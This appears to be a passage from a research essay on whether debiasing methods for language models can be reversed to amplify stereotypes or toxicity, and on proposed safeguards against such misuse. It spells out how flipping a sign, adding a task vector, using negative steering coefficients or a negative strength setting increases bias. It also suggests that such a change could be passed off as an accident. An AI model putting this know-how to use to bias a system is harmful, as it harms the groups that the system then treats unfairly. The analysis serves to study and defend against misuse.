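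Liu and colleagues answer no to the question in their title, based on their own method, DAMP. It changes only the embeddings of occupation words, until the model finds "he" and "she" about equally likely in neutral contexts, and penalises the distance each embedding moves. For the small GPT-2, the stereotype score went from 55.77 to 49.02, perplexity rose only from 25.2 to 26.3, and the language modelling score stayed the same. For the medium model, however, perplexity doubled from 18.5 to 36.9. The stereotype and language modelling scores also come from a small selection of the StereoSet examples, possibly only 57, since most of the language modelling scores are multiples of 1/57.

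### Newer methods and the effect of strength

Newer debiasing methods can leave a model's general performance almost unchanged, depending on how they alter the model. The method in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) changed language modelling scores by 0.2 to 1.42 points, while BiasEdit, a rival editing method, lowered them significantly in every model. In *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025), DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, had a GLUE average of 0.79 before debiasing and 0.79 or 0.80 after. *BiasFreeBench* found tiny changes in general ability after three kinds of further training, but a decline when researchers edited the weights directly.

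Some recent methods also keep most of a model's reasoning ability. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) adapted techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people, and got average bias as low as 2 percent with 90 percent accuracy on reasoning tests. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) reports that its method strongly reduced bias and left general abilities intact, while two rival methods, one based on prompts and one on fine-tuning, noticeably reduced reasoning performance. These results make it unlikely that changing a model's bias always does serious damage, but they all come from efforts to lower bias.

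There is less evidence about raising bias. *BiasGym* (Islam, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) added an artificial word to five language models and trained only that word's vectors to carry a stereotype. Another model then rated the stereotypes in the output from 0 to 3. The average rating rose in all five models, including from 1.34 to 2.00 in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and from 0.79 to 0.97 in Gemma 2. Islam and colleagues did not test general knowledge after raising bias, but the models' other abilities presumably survived because the rest of each model was unchanged. After debiasing, general knowledge fell by about 3 percent on average with one method and not at all with the other. The word was trained on new examples of the stereotype, so this was not a reversal of a debiasing objective.

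Strong interventions can greatly reduce the performance of modern models too. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested feature steering, which changes the strength of internal activity patterns associated with a trait. They steered two Llama models towards 14 traits, such as humour or formality, while the models answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Accuracy fell from 64 to 46 percent in the smaller model and from 86 to 73 percent in the larger one. The smaller model's coherence also fell from 4.57 to 2.24 on a five-point scale.

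The damage varied greatly by trait. The smaller model kept an accuracy of 61 percent when the researchers made it more persuasive, but fell to 25 percent, no better than guessing, when they tried to make it more educational. Asking the models to adopt the traits did not reduce their accuracy, though it changed their behaviour less. Sprejer and colleagues concluded that the steering mechanism caused most of the damage, not the traits themselves. If that also holds for prejudice, making a model more biased would not in itself damage it, but a crude method could still ruin it.

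Applying an intervention too strongly can also weaken the trait it is meant to add. The method in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) makes words typical of a chosen style more likely. Its accuracy rose from 65 to 85 percent as the strength increased from 1.0 to 1.5, then fell at 2.0 and 2.5 because the text had become less fluent, which made the intended style harder to recognise. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work in which weak steering changed behaviour while preserving a model's abilities, but stronger steering increasingly reduced them.

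Reversal therefore probably does defeat itself at some strength. What matters for misuse is how much bias someone could add before reaching that point.

### How much damage could a misuser accept?

Someone who wants to screen documents could accept a lot of damage to the model if they fine-tuned it first. After SentDebias doubled GPT-2's perplexity, the model still averaged 72.63 on GLUE, compared with 73.01 for the original. Meade and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning for each task let the model relearn what it needed. But fine-tuning could also remove the advantage of an over-biased model, as it apparently did in Steed and colleagues' experiment with RoBERTa. A misuser might therefore have to choose between repairing the damage and keeping the effect of the added bias.

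Ranking needs no fluent text, only a score for each candidate, and the bias does not have to decide every case. Suppose a program adds a bonus $b$ to the scores of one group, and damage to the model adds independent random errors with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ to everyone's scores. If the errors follow a bell curve, a favoured candidate beats an equally qualified one from the other group with probability

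$$P=\Phi\left(\frac{b}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. With $b=1$ and $\sigma=1$, this is 76 percent. Doubling the errors lowers it to 64 percent, which is still a large advantage across thousands of applicants. The program would also make more mistakes about who is qualified, but someone whose main aim was to exclude a group might not mind. An employer who also wanted good staff would have more reason to care.

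Text generation can tolerate less damage, because readers can see it. Few people would trust an assistant whose answers were as incoherent as those of the steered Llama models. A propagandist could generate many texts and publish only the readable ones, but the model would have to produce some. OpenAI's accident suggests that a good penalty could solve this problem, at least for a model that generates text. ADEPT's BERT is mainly useful for classifying and comparing text, so visible incoherence would be less of an obstacle to misusing it.

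### The missing experiment

A 2024 Anthropic experiment had much of the design needed to answer this question, though it used feature steering instead of reversed training. The researchers varied the strength of 29 features related to social bias and tested each on two measures of bias, covering 11 kinds, and two of general ability. They could steer the model successfully within a certain range, which they called the "sweet spot". Sprejer and colleagues note that extreme values made the model less coherent and that steering had unpredictable side effects.

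To test Yang and colleagues' prediction directly, researchers would start from one model and compare ordinary ADEPT with all three kinds of reversal, each at several strengths. They should match the versions by how far each moves from the original model, measured on text that none of them used in training. Matching the number of training steps would not be enough, because the same number could change one version much more than another. Researchers would also need a control with randomly assigned words, like Kaneko and Bollegala's, because otherwise they could mistake damage from the training procedure for damage from increased bias.

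For each version, the researchers would need to measure bias and usefulness separately, not with a combined score such as icat. The bias tests should include words outside the training lists and record whether each association follows the stereotype, because a larger bias term could also mean a stronger anti-stereotype. Testing the model in an application without fine-tuning it would show whether the added bias has any practical effect. The researchers could measure usefulness by the model's accuracy in that application, along with perplexity or the equivalent for BERT. They would need to repeat every run several times, since the differences could be as small as some in ADEPT's published results.

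The main result would be a curve of bias gained against usefulness lost, with debiasing on one side and reversal on the other. Let $G(s)$ be the gap between groups in the application at strength $s$, $U(s)$ its usefulness, and $u$ the lowest usefulness that a misuser would accept. The largest gap they could achieve is

$$G^{*}(u)=\max_{s:\,U(s)\ge u}G(s)$$

Reversal defeats itself for a user who requires $u$ if $G^{*}(u)$ is no larger than the original model's gap. The answer could differ between users, because someone ranking applicants might accept a low $u$, while someone generating propaganda would need a higher one.

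Researchers would need to measure both sides of the curve, because small changes are approximately symmetric but larger ones may not be. *Exploring the Personality Traits of LLMs through Latent Features Steering* (2024), for example, uses separate features to strengthen opposite social attributes instead of changing the sign of one feature. The experiment would produce some deliberately prejudiced models, but researchers could publish the measurements without releasing the models, as Islam and colleagues did to reduce the risk of harm.

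## Can debiasing methods for large language models be reversed, and what would that add?

Researchers have measured parts of such a curve in large language models, but seldom both sides. Their methods act on a model's prompt, its weights, its internal activations or a few selected layers, and reversal means something different in each case. Several of the studies also measure toxicity (rude, threatening or obscene language), which can occur without stereotyping. Stereotyping can also appear in polite text, such as a job reference.

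### Prompts

Some debiasing methods include a written description of the behaviour they should reduce. In *Debiasing should be Good and Bad*, Morabito, Kabbara and Emami (2023) proposed reversing that description as a test. They argue that if a method works for the reason its designers give, the opposite description should make the model behave worse than it does without debiasing. They also replaced the description with random characters and with blanks to measure how much of the effect came from the rest of the procedure.

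They first tested Self-Debiasing, a 2021 method that changes how a model picks its next word. The program runs the model twice on the same text, once normally and once after a warning that the text contains, for example, disrespectful language. Words that become more likely after the warning are presumably the disrespectful ones, so the program makes them less likely. If $p(w)$ is a word's normal probability and $p_{warn}(w)$ is its probability after the warning, the new probability is

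$$p_{new}(w)\propto p(w)\,e^{-\lambda\max(0,\;p_{warn}(w)-p(w))}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. At the strongest setting in the tests, $\lambda=100$, a word that rises from 2 to 5 percent after the warning keeps only about a twentieth of its original weight.

The second method, which Morabito and colleagues designed themselves, tells the model to be polite, respectful and kind. They tested both methods on 1,200 sentence openings with very high toxicity ratings, and an automated classifier checked the continuations for six kinds of toxic language. The table gives the average percentage across the six.

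| Method and model | No debiasing | Original description | Opposite description | Random characters | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Debiasing, GPT-2 | 22.2 | 9.7 | 13.0 | 15.8 | 19.0 |
| Instruction, GPT-3 | 11.9 | 7.2 | 32.6 | 13.4 | 10.5 |
| Instruction, GPT-2 | 22.2 | 27.3 | 32.7 | 23.3 | 22.8 |

Self-Debiasing failed the test because reversing only the description would still make the model less toxic. The opposite description achieved almost three quarters of the usual reduction in toxicity, and random characters achieved half. GPT-2 may respond more to a description's topic than to its meaning, since texts about politeness and rudeness share much of their vocabulary.

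A user could still reverse Self-Debiasing by making $\lambda$ negative. The word in the example would then get 20 times its original weight instead of a twentieth. Morabito and colleagues changed the description but not the sign of $\lambda$, so they did not measure the effect of a negative $\lambda$.

The instruction method passed the test on GPT-3, where the opposite instruction nearly tripled average toxicity. With ordinary sentence openings, it raised average toxicity from 0.06 to 7.3 percent. The method failed in a different way on GPT-2, where both the polite and the hostile instruction made the output more toxic. Morabito and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 could not use context well enough for the method to work. In a preliminary trial, ChatGPT repeatedly refused to continue the text.

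These models are now several generations old, and the study provides little evidence about stereotypes. The category closest to prejudice, attacks on someone's identity, rose from 1.7 to 5.3 percent on GPT-3, while profanity rose from 21.1 to 66.5 percent. Morabito and colleagues did not test general ability, but an instruction does not change the model's weights, so any loss of ability should disappear once the user removes the instruction.

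### Weights

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and the difference between the weights after and before is a task vector. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, showed that researchers can add or subtract this difference like an ordinary vector:

$$\tau=\theta_{after}-\theta_{before},\qquad \theta_{new}=\theta_{before}+\lambda\tau$$

To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues first fine-tuned it on highly toxic online comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. Adding the vector instead, with $\lambda=1$, produces the toxic fine-tuned model, so reversing this method is the same as ordinary fine-tuning on toxic text. They measured both directions using 1,000 outputs from each model and its perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

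| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Toxic task vector added | 57 | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8 | 16.9 |
| Random vector added | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8 | 17.2 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0 | over 10 billion |

The model lost slightly less fluency when the researchers made it twelve times as toxic than when they made it one-sixth as toxic. Changing the sign of the training loss can affect a model very differently from changing the sign of the task vector. When the researchers reversed the loss instead (last row), the model produced nothing toxic, but only because it could no longer produce normal language.

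The toxic model probably stayed fluent because it was trained to predict real sentences, which reinforced its ability to produce ordinary language while making it toxic. ADEPT's bias term doesn't train a model to predict sentences, so the experiment doesn't show how much a reversed ADEPT would damage fluency.

In *Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning*, Dige, Singh and colleagues (2024) used the same approach on stereotypes. They fine-tuned four models on 14,872 stereotyped sentences and abusive comments, then subtracted part of the resulting task vector from each original model. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the CrowS-Pairs score fell from 66.7 to 58.8, where 50 is ideal. Perplexity rose only from 8.79 to 8.89, and trivia accuracy fell from 62.0 to 61.8 percent. Subtracting the whole vector reduced bias further, but trivia accuracy fell to 57.3 percent and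 commonsense reasoning from 59.2 to 52.4 percent.

Dige and colleagues had to create a more biased version of every model they wanted to debias, but they report no bias scores for these intermediate models. If adding part of the vector changed LLaMA-2's score as much as subtracting it did, the score would have risen to about 74.6. This is a guess, since the two effects may not be equal for changes this large.

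If a developer published both the original and debiased models, anyone could also work out the direction that makes the model more biased, without seeing any of the stereotyped sentences. The debiased weights equal $\theta_{before}-\lambda\tau$, so subtracting them from the original weights leaves $\lambda\tau$, the bias vector multiplied by a constant, apart from rounding errors.

A second method in the same study adjusts only the weights that seem most involved in choosing a stereotyped answer. It lowers the probability of that answer, so swapping the answers would presumably make the method increase bias. Dige and colleagues tested it only for debiasing, where it lowered LLaMA-2's trivia accuracy from 62.0 to 49.0 percent and reduced bias less than the task vector did.

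Task vectors can also affect how an application treats different groups. In *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a separate copy of a model on examples about each group, such as hate speech about women or about men, and added the task vectors together. They scaled the sum by a single coefficient, and changing it altered the gaps between groups in how often the classifier flagged posts and how often it was wrong. The researchers found settings that narrowed the gaps without much loss of accuracy. But they warn that improving results for one group can make them worse for another, so raising the coefficient does not consistently increase or reduce bias.

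### Activations

Steering leaves the weights unchanged and alters the numbers inside a model while it processes text. Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Perspectives*, built steering vectors for eight kinds of bias, including age, race and disability. They used questions from BBQ, a bias test in which a model may have to say, for instance, which of two men was driving a car when the text gives no clue. For each kind of bias they compared the model's activations on 300 pairs of more and less stereotyped answers, and found the direction that best separated them. They then added a multiple of this direction to the activations:

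$$h_{new}=h+\lambda w$$

A positive $\lambda$ pushes the model towards less stereotyped answers, and a negative one should do the opposite. Siddique and colleagues tried values from −2 to 2 on Mistral 7B, and on average 1.6 worked best for debiasing. Average accuracy on a separate set of BBQ questions then rose from about 52 to 65 percent, while accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 50.7 to 46.8 percent.

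They did not analyse the negative values separately. Lower BBQ accuracy alone would not have shown that the model had become more prejudiced, because a model whose general performance has degraded also gets more questions wrong. Positive values gave inconsistent results across tests. The vector for religion raised BBQ accuracy from 51.2 to 58.0 percent but lowered the combined StereoSet score from 87.6 to 83.5.

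A steering vector can represent gender itself instead of stereotyped answers about it. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, found such vectors in eight models. Their formula adds a multiple of the gender component that the text already has:

$$h_{new}=h+\lambda\,\text{proj}_v(h)$$

Steering changes a component of size $c$ to $(1+\lambda)c$, which is the same operation as enlarging or shrinking the gender component of a static word vector. For example, it changes a sentence's gender component of 0.3, towards female, to $0.3(1+\lambda)$, and another's component of −0.1, towards male, to $-0.1(1+\lambda)$.

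| Coefficient $\lambda$ | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| −1 (debiasing) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| −2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

Cyberey and colleagues write that a positive coefficient makes the model more biased towards women and a negative one makes it more biased towards men. But in their formula, a positive coefficient strengthens whichever lean a sentence already has, and only a coefficient below −1 reverses it.

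An experiment with Qwen-1.8B, a small Chinese model, fits the formula. The model had to fill in a pronoun in sentences about people such as surgeons. After the researchers adjusted for the average activation on these sentences, a coefficient of −2 debiased the model too much and reversed its bias. Sentences that had favoured "he" now favoured "she" to a similar degree, and vice versa. The researchers did not try positive coefficients on this test, which would have been the direct way to strengthen the original bias.

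With a coefficient of −1, the average strength of the models' gender associations fell from 0.49–0.65 to 0.02–0.37. Cyberey and colleagues measured these associations by asking each model which gender a sentence described. Some of the sentences stated the gender outright, and a model that can no longer answer in those cases has lost useful information as well as bias, so part of the fall may be a loss of comprehension. The researchers did not test general ability.

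Steering can also increase bias by accident. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) describes text-steered image models whose racial bias grew as the steering got stronger.

### Model editing

Model editing began as a way to correct individual facts in a language model, such as the name of an orchestra's conductor. BiasEdit, which Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, introduced, applies it to stereotypes. Small additional networks learn to predict how a few of the model's layers should change. They train on StereoSet sentences. If $P_s$ and $P_a$ stand for the edited model's probabilities for the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped versions of a sentence, the debiasing term is

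$$L_d=KL(P_s\,\|\,P_a)+KL(P_a\,\|\,P_s)$$

A second term penalises any change in the probability of the meaningless version. The design is therefore close to ADEPT's, but it acts on whole sentences instead of embeddings.

BiasEdit lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's StereoSet stereotype score for gender from 72.3 to 49.2, close to the ideal of 50. The model's language modelling score fell from 95.8 to 82.4. Xu and colleagues describe the effect on language ability as small, but a loss of 13 points is a lot for a method meant to preserve it. Accuracy on three other tests fell by between 0.1 and 4.8 points. In GPT-2 medium, the language modelling score fell by 8.8 points with the protective term and by 52.4 points without it.

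Xu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use BiasEdit to make a model more biased, but they did not test this. Their "gender reversal" test instead swaps words like "boys" and "girls" in the test sentences to check that the debiasing still works. Like ADEPT's formula, theirs does not specify a direction of bias, so reversing it would tend to strengthen Llama 3's existing biases, which are mostly stereotypical. It also lacks the upper limit that ADEPT's has, so a reversed version could keep making one sentence less likely long after the other had become clearly more likely.

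Ordinary BiasEdit increased bias in at least one test. When the researchers replaced words in the StereoSet sentences with synonyms, Mistral 7B's gender score was 48.2 before debiasing and 58.2 afterwards. The edits removed a preference for particular stereotyped words but apparently created one for their synonyms.

### Reversibility as a risk and as a test

Only two of these experiments, the hostile instruction to GPT-3 and the toxic task vector in GPT-2, deliberately produced a large rise in harmful output, and both measured toxicity. The mirror-image result in Qwen-1.8B is about stereotypes, but it reversed the model's existing leanings instead of strengthening them. For the other methods, including Self-Debiasing with a negative $\lambda$, steering vectors with the opposite sign, and a reversed BiasEdit, amplification is still only a prediction from the formulas. None of these studies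 measured how much a reversed debiasing method strengthened ordinary stereotypes and how much it reduced general ability.

If the predictions are right, publishing a debiasing method also publishes a way to increase bias. But Morabito and colleagues treat amplification as a good sign, because a method that reduces toxicity regardless of its description is not responding to the description. This matters in practice because ideas about offensive language vary between societies and change over time. A user who rewrites the description to suit another country needs to know that the method will follow it.

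This complicates the search for debiasing methods that nobody can reverse. Such a method would be safer in one respect, but it would fail the test of Morabito and colleagues, and users would have less reason to believe that it works as described.

Morabito and colleagues acknowledge that the test has limits. It applies only to methods that use a description with an opposite, and ADEPT's word lists have no opposite. A method that fails the test can still be useful. Self-Debiasing reduced toxicity more with the correct description than with any other, so the description had some effect.

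Steering in both directions has a legitimate use in auditing. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) measured how much a model's decisions depend on race or gender. They removed the existing race or gender component from the model's activations and added a chosen amount of it, from one extreme to the other. The slope of the line relating the decision to the amount added shows how strongly the decision depends on that component. The usual method is to change a word or a name in the input and see whether the decision changes.

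They simulated four uses of language models: criminal trials, credit scoring, university admissions and medical diagnosis. In the trials, the model had to convict or acquit a defendant based on one quoted remark. Saul-7B, a model trained on legal documents, convicted speakers of African American English 2.9 percentage points more often than speakers of mainstream white English. With steering, its sensitivity score for race was 19.7, by far the highest of the four models tested. In admissions and medicine, both kinds of audit usually found differences of less than one percentage point, which suggests steering does not find bias everywhere.

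A high sensitivity score could still be an artefact of altering the model, so Cyberey and colleagues looked for the same bias with ordinary inputs. Stating an applicant's gender changed Llama 3.1's predicted rate of bad credit by only 0.7 points, in favour of women, compared with 5.1 points for steering. When they used strongly male or female first names instead, the difference was 4.3 points, so the bias did appear with ordinary inputs, but not when gender was stated outright. Other results are less secure. Saul-7B's score was 4.6 instead of 19.7 with a second race vector made from different texts.

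This kind of steering moves every case the same way, so it doesn't necessarily make a model discriminate. Pushing a model towards one race raised conviction rates for speakers of both dialects. Widening the gap between groups would require enlarging the differences between cases, as the multiplying formula in the 2025 paper can do, or steering only some people's cases.

### Compared with fine-tuning or a hostile prompt

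Telling a model to be prejudiced, or fine-tuning it on prejudiced text, is simpler than reversing a debiasing method. Islam and colleagues used fine-tuning to train stereotypes into five models without a reversed debiasing objective.

Reversing a debiasing method saves little effort over other ways of making a model biased. A hostile prompt takes one sentence to write. Task vector debiasing, when reversed, is simply fine-tuning, so it takes exactly the same compute. Xu and colleagues trained BiasEdit's gender networks for Mistral 7B in about five hours on one graphics processor, but modest fine-tuning of a model that size also takes little compute. Steering vectors need the least data, with 300 pairs of answers for each kind of bias in the study by Siddique and colleagues. That is a small advantage because prejudiced text is easy to find, and both Ilharco and colleagues and Dige and colleagues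 took theirs from public collections.

Reversal also wouldn't usually give more people the ability to create a biased model. A prompt works on any model that follows it, including one that people can use only through a company's website. Task vectors, steering, editing and ADEPT all require access to the model's weights or activations, and people with that access can generally fine-tune the model as well. Morabito and colleagues could not try Self-Debiasing on GPT-3 because OpenAI did not give them the full word probabilities. So a reversed debiasing method would not help an outsider bias a closed model that refuses hostile instructions.

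The exception is a product with an adjustable debiasing control. Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues used a single coefficient partly because toolkits for task vectors give users one too. If a company let customers set the strength of debiasing and accepted negative values, a customer without access to the weights could increase the model's bias.

Some of these methods might have an advantage in precision. When Cyberey and colleagues steered gender in the credit models, they checked how much of the variation in the predictions came from other facts, such as credit history. For the five most important facts, that share changed by at most 0.01, compared with up to 0.07 when they added first names to the applications. This would be useful to someone who wanted a model to be prejudiced but otherwise judge loans normally. Fine-tuning can be much less precise. When Siddique and colleagues fine-tuned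 Mistral 7B on the BBQ questions, its general knowledge score fell from 50.7 to 27.3 percent. But this depends on the training text, since GPT-2 lost almost no fluency when Ilharco and colleagues made it toxic.

Steering also did not begin as a debiasing technique. Researchers use it for honesty, refusals and many other traits, so someone who wanted to misuse it could build a gender vector without reading a paper on debiasing.

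Reversed debiasing objectives are also less precise because many don't let the user choose the prejudice. Reversing ADEPT or BiasEdit would mostly exaggerate what a model has already learned, whereas fine-tuning can teach it a particular claim about a particular group, even one it has never encountered. Weight changes can also affect groups that nobody selected. When Dige and colleagues debiased the smallest of their models, its CrowS-Pairs score for nationality fell from 60.2 to 48.6, although nationality was not one of the categories in their StereoSet training sentences. Adding the vector instead of subtracting it might spread prejudice just as widely.

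Reversal may be distinctive mainly because it makes the intention to bias a model easier to hide. Anyone who reads a hostile prompt or a folder of prejudiced training text can see its purpose. A reversed ADEPT would need only ordinary news sentences and lists of harmless words, and its code could differ from the published version by one minus sign. An employee who made that change on purpose could plausibly call it a mistake. The resulting bias might also be hard to notice in use, especially in a model that ranks people instead of writing about them, but fine-tuning can produce subtle bias too.

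A team could also reverse debiasing by accident if it got the sign wrong. If it used the method of Ilharco and colleagues but added the task vector instead of subtracting it, 57 percent of the model's outputs would be toxic instead of 0.8 percent. The model's perplexity would be 16.6, slightly better than the correct version's 16.9, so a fluency check alone would not reveal the error. Someone would notice the toxicity after reading a few outputs, but a team that made the same mistake with a vector for stereotypes might have to measure the model's bias again to find out.

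## What have researchers and institutions proposed to discourage misuse?

In December 2026, twelve differently worded searches of arXiv, a public repository of papers, found six papers besides ADEPT that present a debiasing method and acknowledge that someone could use it to increase bias. The searches were not a systematic survey, so there are probably others.

Xu and colleagues write that people could immorally use BiasEdit, their model editing method, to make models more biased. They "advocate for the responsible use" of it but don't say how to bring that about, and their code is public.

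The statement closest to ADEPT's is in *Mitigating Bias for Question Answering Models by Tracking Bias Influence* (2023), which mentions amplifying bias by "taking a negation" of the training signal. Its authors add that they do not expect anyone to release a model trained with their method before further safety checks. That is sensible, but nobody is assigned to do the checks. *Keeping Up with the Language Models* (2023), a paper on bias audits, points out that a malicious person could build a benchmark too shallow to expose a model's bias, so the reliability of a safety check depends on who chooses the test.

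*Controlling Bias Exposure for Fair Interpretable Predictions* (2022) presents a method that limits how much a model relies on biased parts of a text. Running its constraint "in a reversed way" would preserve those parts instead. The paper recommends audits by everyone with a stake in the system, and asks anyone who deploys it to display the supposedly debiased text the model relied on. The display might reveal that a team had reversed the constraint by mistake, but someone who did it on purpose would presumably leave the display out.

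*Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) raises the concern that the strongly biased models deliberately built for its experiments could end up in real applications. *GRADIEND* (2025) also covers both debiasing and deliberate amplification of bias. It warns against reinforcing stereotypes, and its code is public.

The sixth paper, *Debiasing CLIP* (2025), is about a model that matches images with text. It concedes that its methods "could, in principle, be reversed", but argues that they do more good by showing how biases arise in training. Yang and colleagues predicted that reversal would ruin the model, but none of the six statements includes a similar prediction.

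Many debiasing researchers don't discuss misuse. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* describes a method that swaps datasets during training to keep a bias from turning into its opposite. The paper treats this reversal only as a technical problem, and its ethics statement does not mention misuse.

### Advice for users of the code

Studies that locate bias inside a model, without necessarily removing it, include similar warnings. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026), which studies search systems, acknowledges that its findings could help someone amplify bias. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggests that researchers publish such tools together with documented debiasing protocols. If a debiasing method is reversible, however, clear instructions for reducing bias also show how to increase it.

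*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of steering moral concepts, recommends that anyone who releases code for changing a model's behaviour include clear documentation, conservative default settings and scripts that track changes in bias, toxicity and refusals. In debiasing code, a conservative default might reject negative values for the debiasing strength, and a script could compare bias before and after each run. These measures would probably catch many accidental reversals but would hardly slow down a deliberate one, since anyone with the code can delete the script.

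*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an image system that users steer with written instructions, and suggests research into rejecting malicious instructions. A company could reject such instructions on its own servers, but not in a model that people download and run themselves.

Some misuses don't require reversing the debiasing objective, so a safeguard that checked only for a flipped sign would miss them. *From Global to Local* (2025) warns that surveillance operators could use debiasing to target marginalised people, presumably because a system that works equally well for everyone also identifies minorities more accurately. *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations* (2023) presents an algorithm that matches texts with personal attributes in order to erase those attributes, and notes that someone could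 use the matching step to link people's records instead. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) mentions a small risk that future users could profile vulnerable groups.

### Releasing stereotypes as data

Debiasing research also produces collections of stereotyped sentences, which could also be misused. Raj and colleagues, who adapted psychological techniques for reducing prejudice, had a language model write biased statements about many social groups. They paired each statement with a debiased response and documented how they made the collection. They released it for auditing and bias reduction, and discouraged its use as a "stereotype inventory".

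*WarBias* (2026), a test of stereotypes about veterans and people displaced by war, argues that the risk of misuse is low because the stereotypes are already public and each is paired with a counter-stereotype. The first reason is fairly convincing, since someone seeking to misuse the test gains little from sentences that are easy to find or write.

The second measure, pairing, is weaker. It gives human readers useful context, but a misuser could train on the stereotypes alone, or swap the two halves as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did with their word pairs. Each training run by Raj and colleagues used only 500 debiasing examples, so a misuser might not need many either.

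### Conference checklists

Large AI conferences ask researchers to consider misuse before publication. NeurIPS, one of the biggest, has a checklist with a question about safeguards for releasing data or models "that have a high risk for misuse". Its guidelines suggest conditions of use, restricted access or safety filters. NeurIPS acknowledges that providing effective safeguards is difficult and asks only for a good-faith effort.

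Fairness researchers can easily conclude that the question doesn't apply to their work. *FairNet* (2025), which presents a method for correcting unfair models, answers "NA" because its purpose is to improve fairness and accuracy. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) gives the same answer because it releases no risky data or models, and *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) gives much the same reason. The second reason is better because the question is about data and models rather than formulas, whereas a good purpose doesn't show that a method is safe when other people use it.

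Another part of the checklist covers harm to society. Under its guidance, which *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reproduces, researchers need not point out that a generic algorithm for training neural networks could help people make deepfakes faster. A debiasing objective falls between a generic algorithm and a dangerous model. It is not harmful as published, but the reversed objective has an obvious harmful use, so a sentence like the one in ADEPT seems appropriate.

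The conference has leverage only over people who want to publish there. Someone who downloads the code a year later never sees the form.

### A checklist for dual use

Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) argued in *Thorny Roses* that existing checklists for language technology did not cover dual use properly. They defined dual use as the malicious reuse of research products whose creators had no harmful intent. Reversing ADEPT to keep women out of engineering jobs would count as dual use. The definition excludes unintended harm, such as harm caused by a programmer's sign error.

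They based their checklist on a 2022 survey, in which 77 percent of respondents considered dual use somewhat or very important to their own research, but only 46 percent thought about it often or always. When asked how they prevented misuse, 31.8 percent said they did nothing, which was the most common answer, and 22.7 percent said they chose tasks that seemed hard to misuse. Only 37.5 percent felt positive about the support their institutions gave them.

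These figures come from 48 people who completed the survey, out of 256 who began it, and nearly all of them worked in Europe or North America. Kaffee and colleagues suspect that people already interested in the topic of misuse were more likely to finish. If so, the wider field may do even less to prevent misuse than the figures suggest.

Respondents also rated how easily people could misuse the tasks they worked on. Ethics research, where debiasing would most naturally belong, averaged 4.1 out of 5, second only to applications at 4.3. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, averaged 3.0. Some of these averages may rest on as few as three answers, but at least some people who work on ethics saw a risk of misuse in their work despite its good intentions.

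The checklist has eight questions. The first five cover whether researchers have stated the intended use of their work, and whether others could use it for surveillance, military purposes, the oppression of marginalised groups or manipulation. The last three cover whether the researchers used available resources to limit misuse, whether they had ethics training that covered misuse, and whether an ethics board reviewed and approved the work.

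A debiasing paper should probably answer yes to the checklist's question about oppression, but that answer doesn't require the researchers to do anything specific. Yang and colleagues could have completed the checklist without testing whether reversal degrades the embeddings. A more demanding version could ask researchers to run their method backwards and report the result, as Morabito and colleagues did with written descriptions. Morabito and colleagues warn that their test is for research and is not a "foolproof ethical check".

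Kaffee and colleagues note that most ethics boards consider the people who take part in a study and rarely its effects on society. They describe a proposal for an Ethics and Society Review, which would examine those effects when researchers submit their plans. Researchers could still change the project at that stage, but reviewers may not yet know what its formula will look like.

Kaffee and colleagues intend the checklist as a starting point for discussion. Its main benefit may be to prompt researchers to think about misuse at the end of a project too. The survey respondents mostly considered misuse while choosing a topic and while writing, and less after submitting the paper, which is often when the code becomes public.

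### Licences and restricted access

A licence can forbid some uses of code or a model. Under copyright, people normally need the owner's permission to copy software, so the owner can grant it on the condition that, for example, nobody uses the software to discriminate. Anyone who breaks the condition loses permission, and the owner can sue.

To enforce a licence, the code's owner has to discover the breach, which is difficult if the modified code runs on a company's private computers, and then pay for a lawsuit. A university laboratory is unlikely to do either. Copyright protects the code but not the mathematical idea behind it. ADEPT's bias term fits on one line, so a competent programmer could write a new version from the paper without being bound by the licence.

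A restrictive licence still has some value. Honest users can learn from it what the researchers consider unacceptable, and a company's lawyers may refuse to let employees ignore it. But software with such conditions does not meet the usual definition of open source, which forbids restrictions on the purpose of use, so some honest developers might avoid it.

In a gated release, users must apply for access or can use the model only through the developer's website. In a staged release, the developer first publishes a weaker version or a small part and watches how people use it. The developer enforces both and can cut off a user who breaks the rules, unless the user has already received the files.

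Restricting access works best for things that are hard to make. Withholding a large model's weights hinders misuse because training one from scratch is expensive, but withholding a debiasing program does little to prevent misuse if the paper explains the method.

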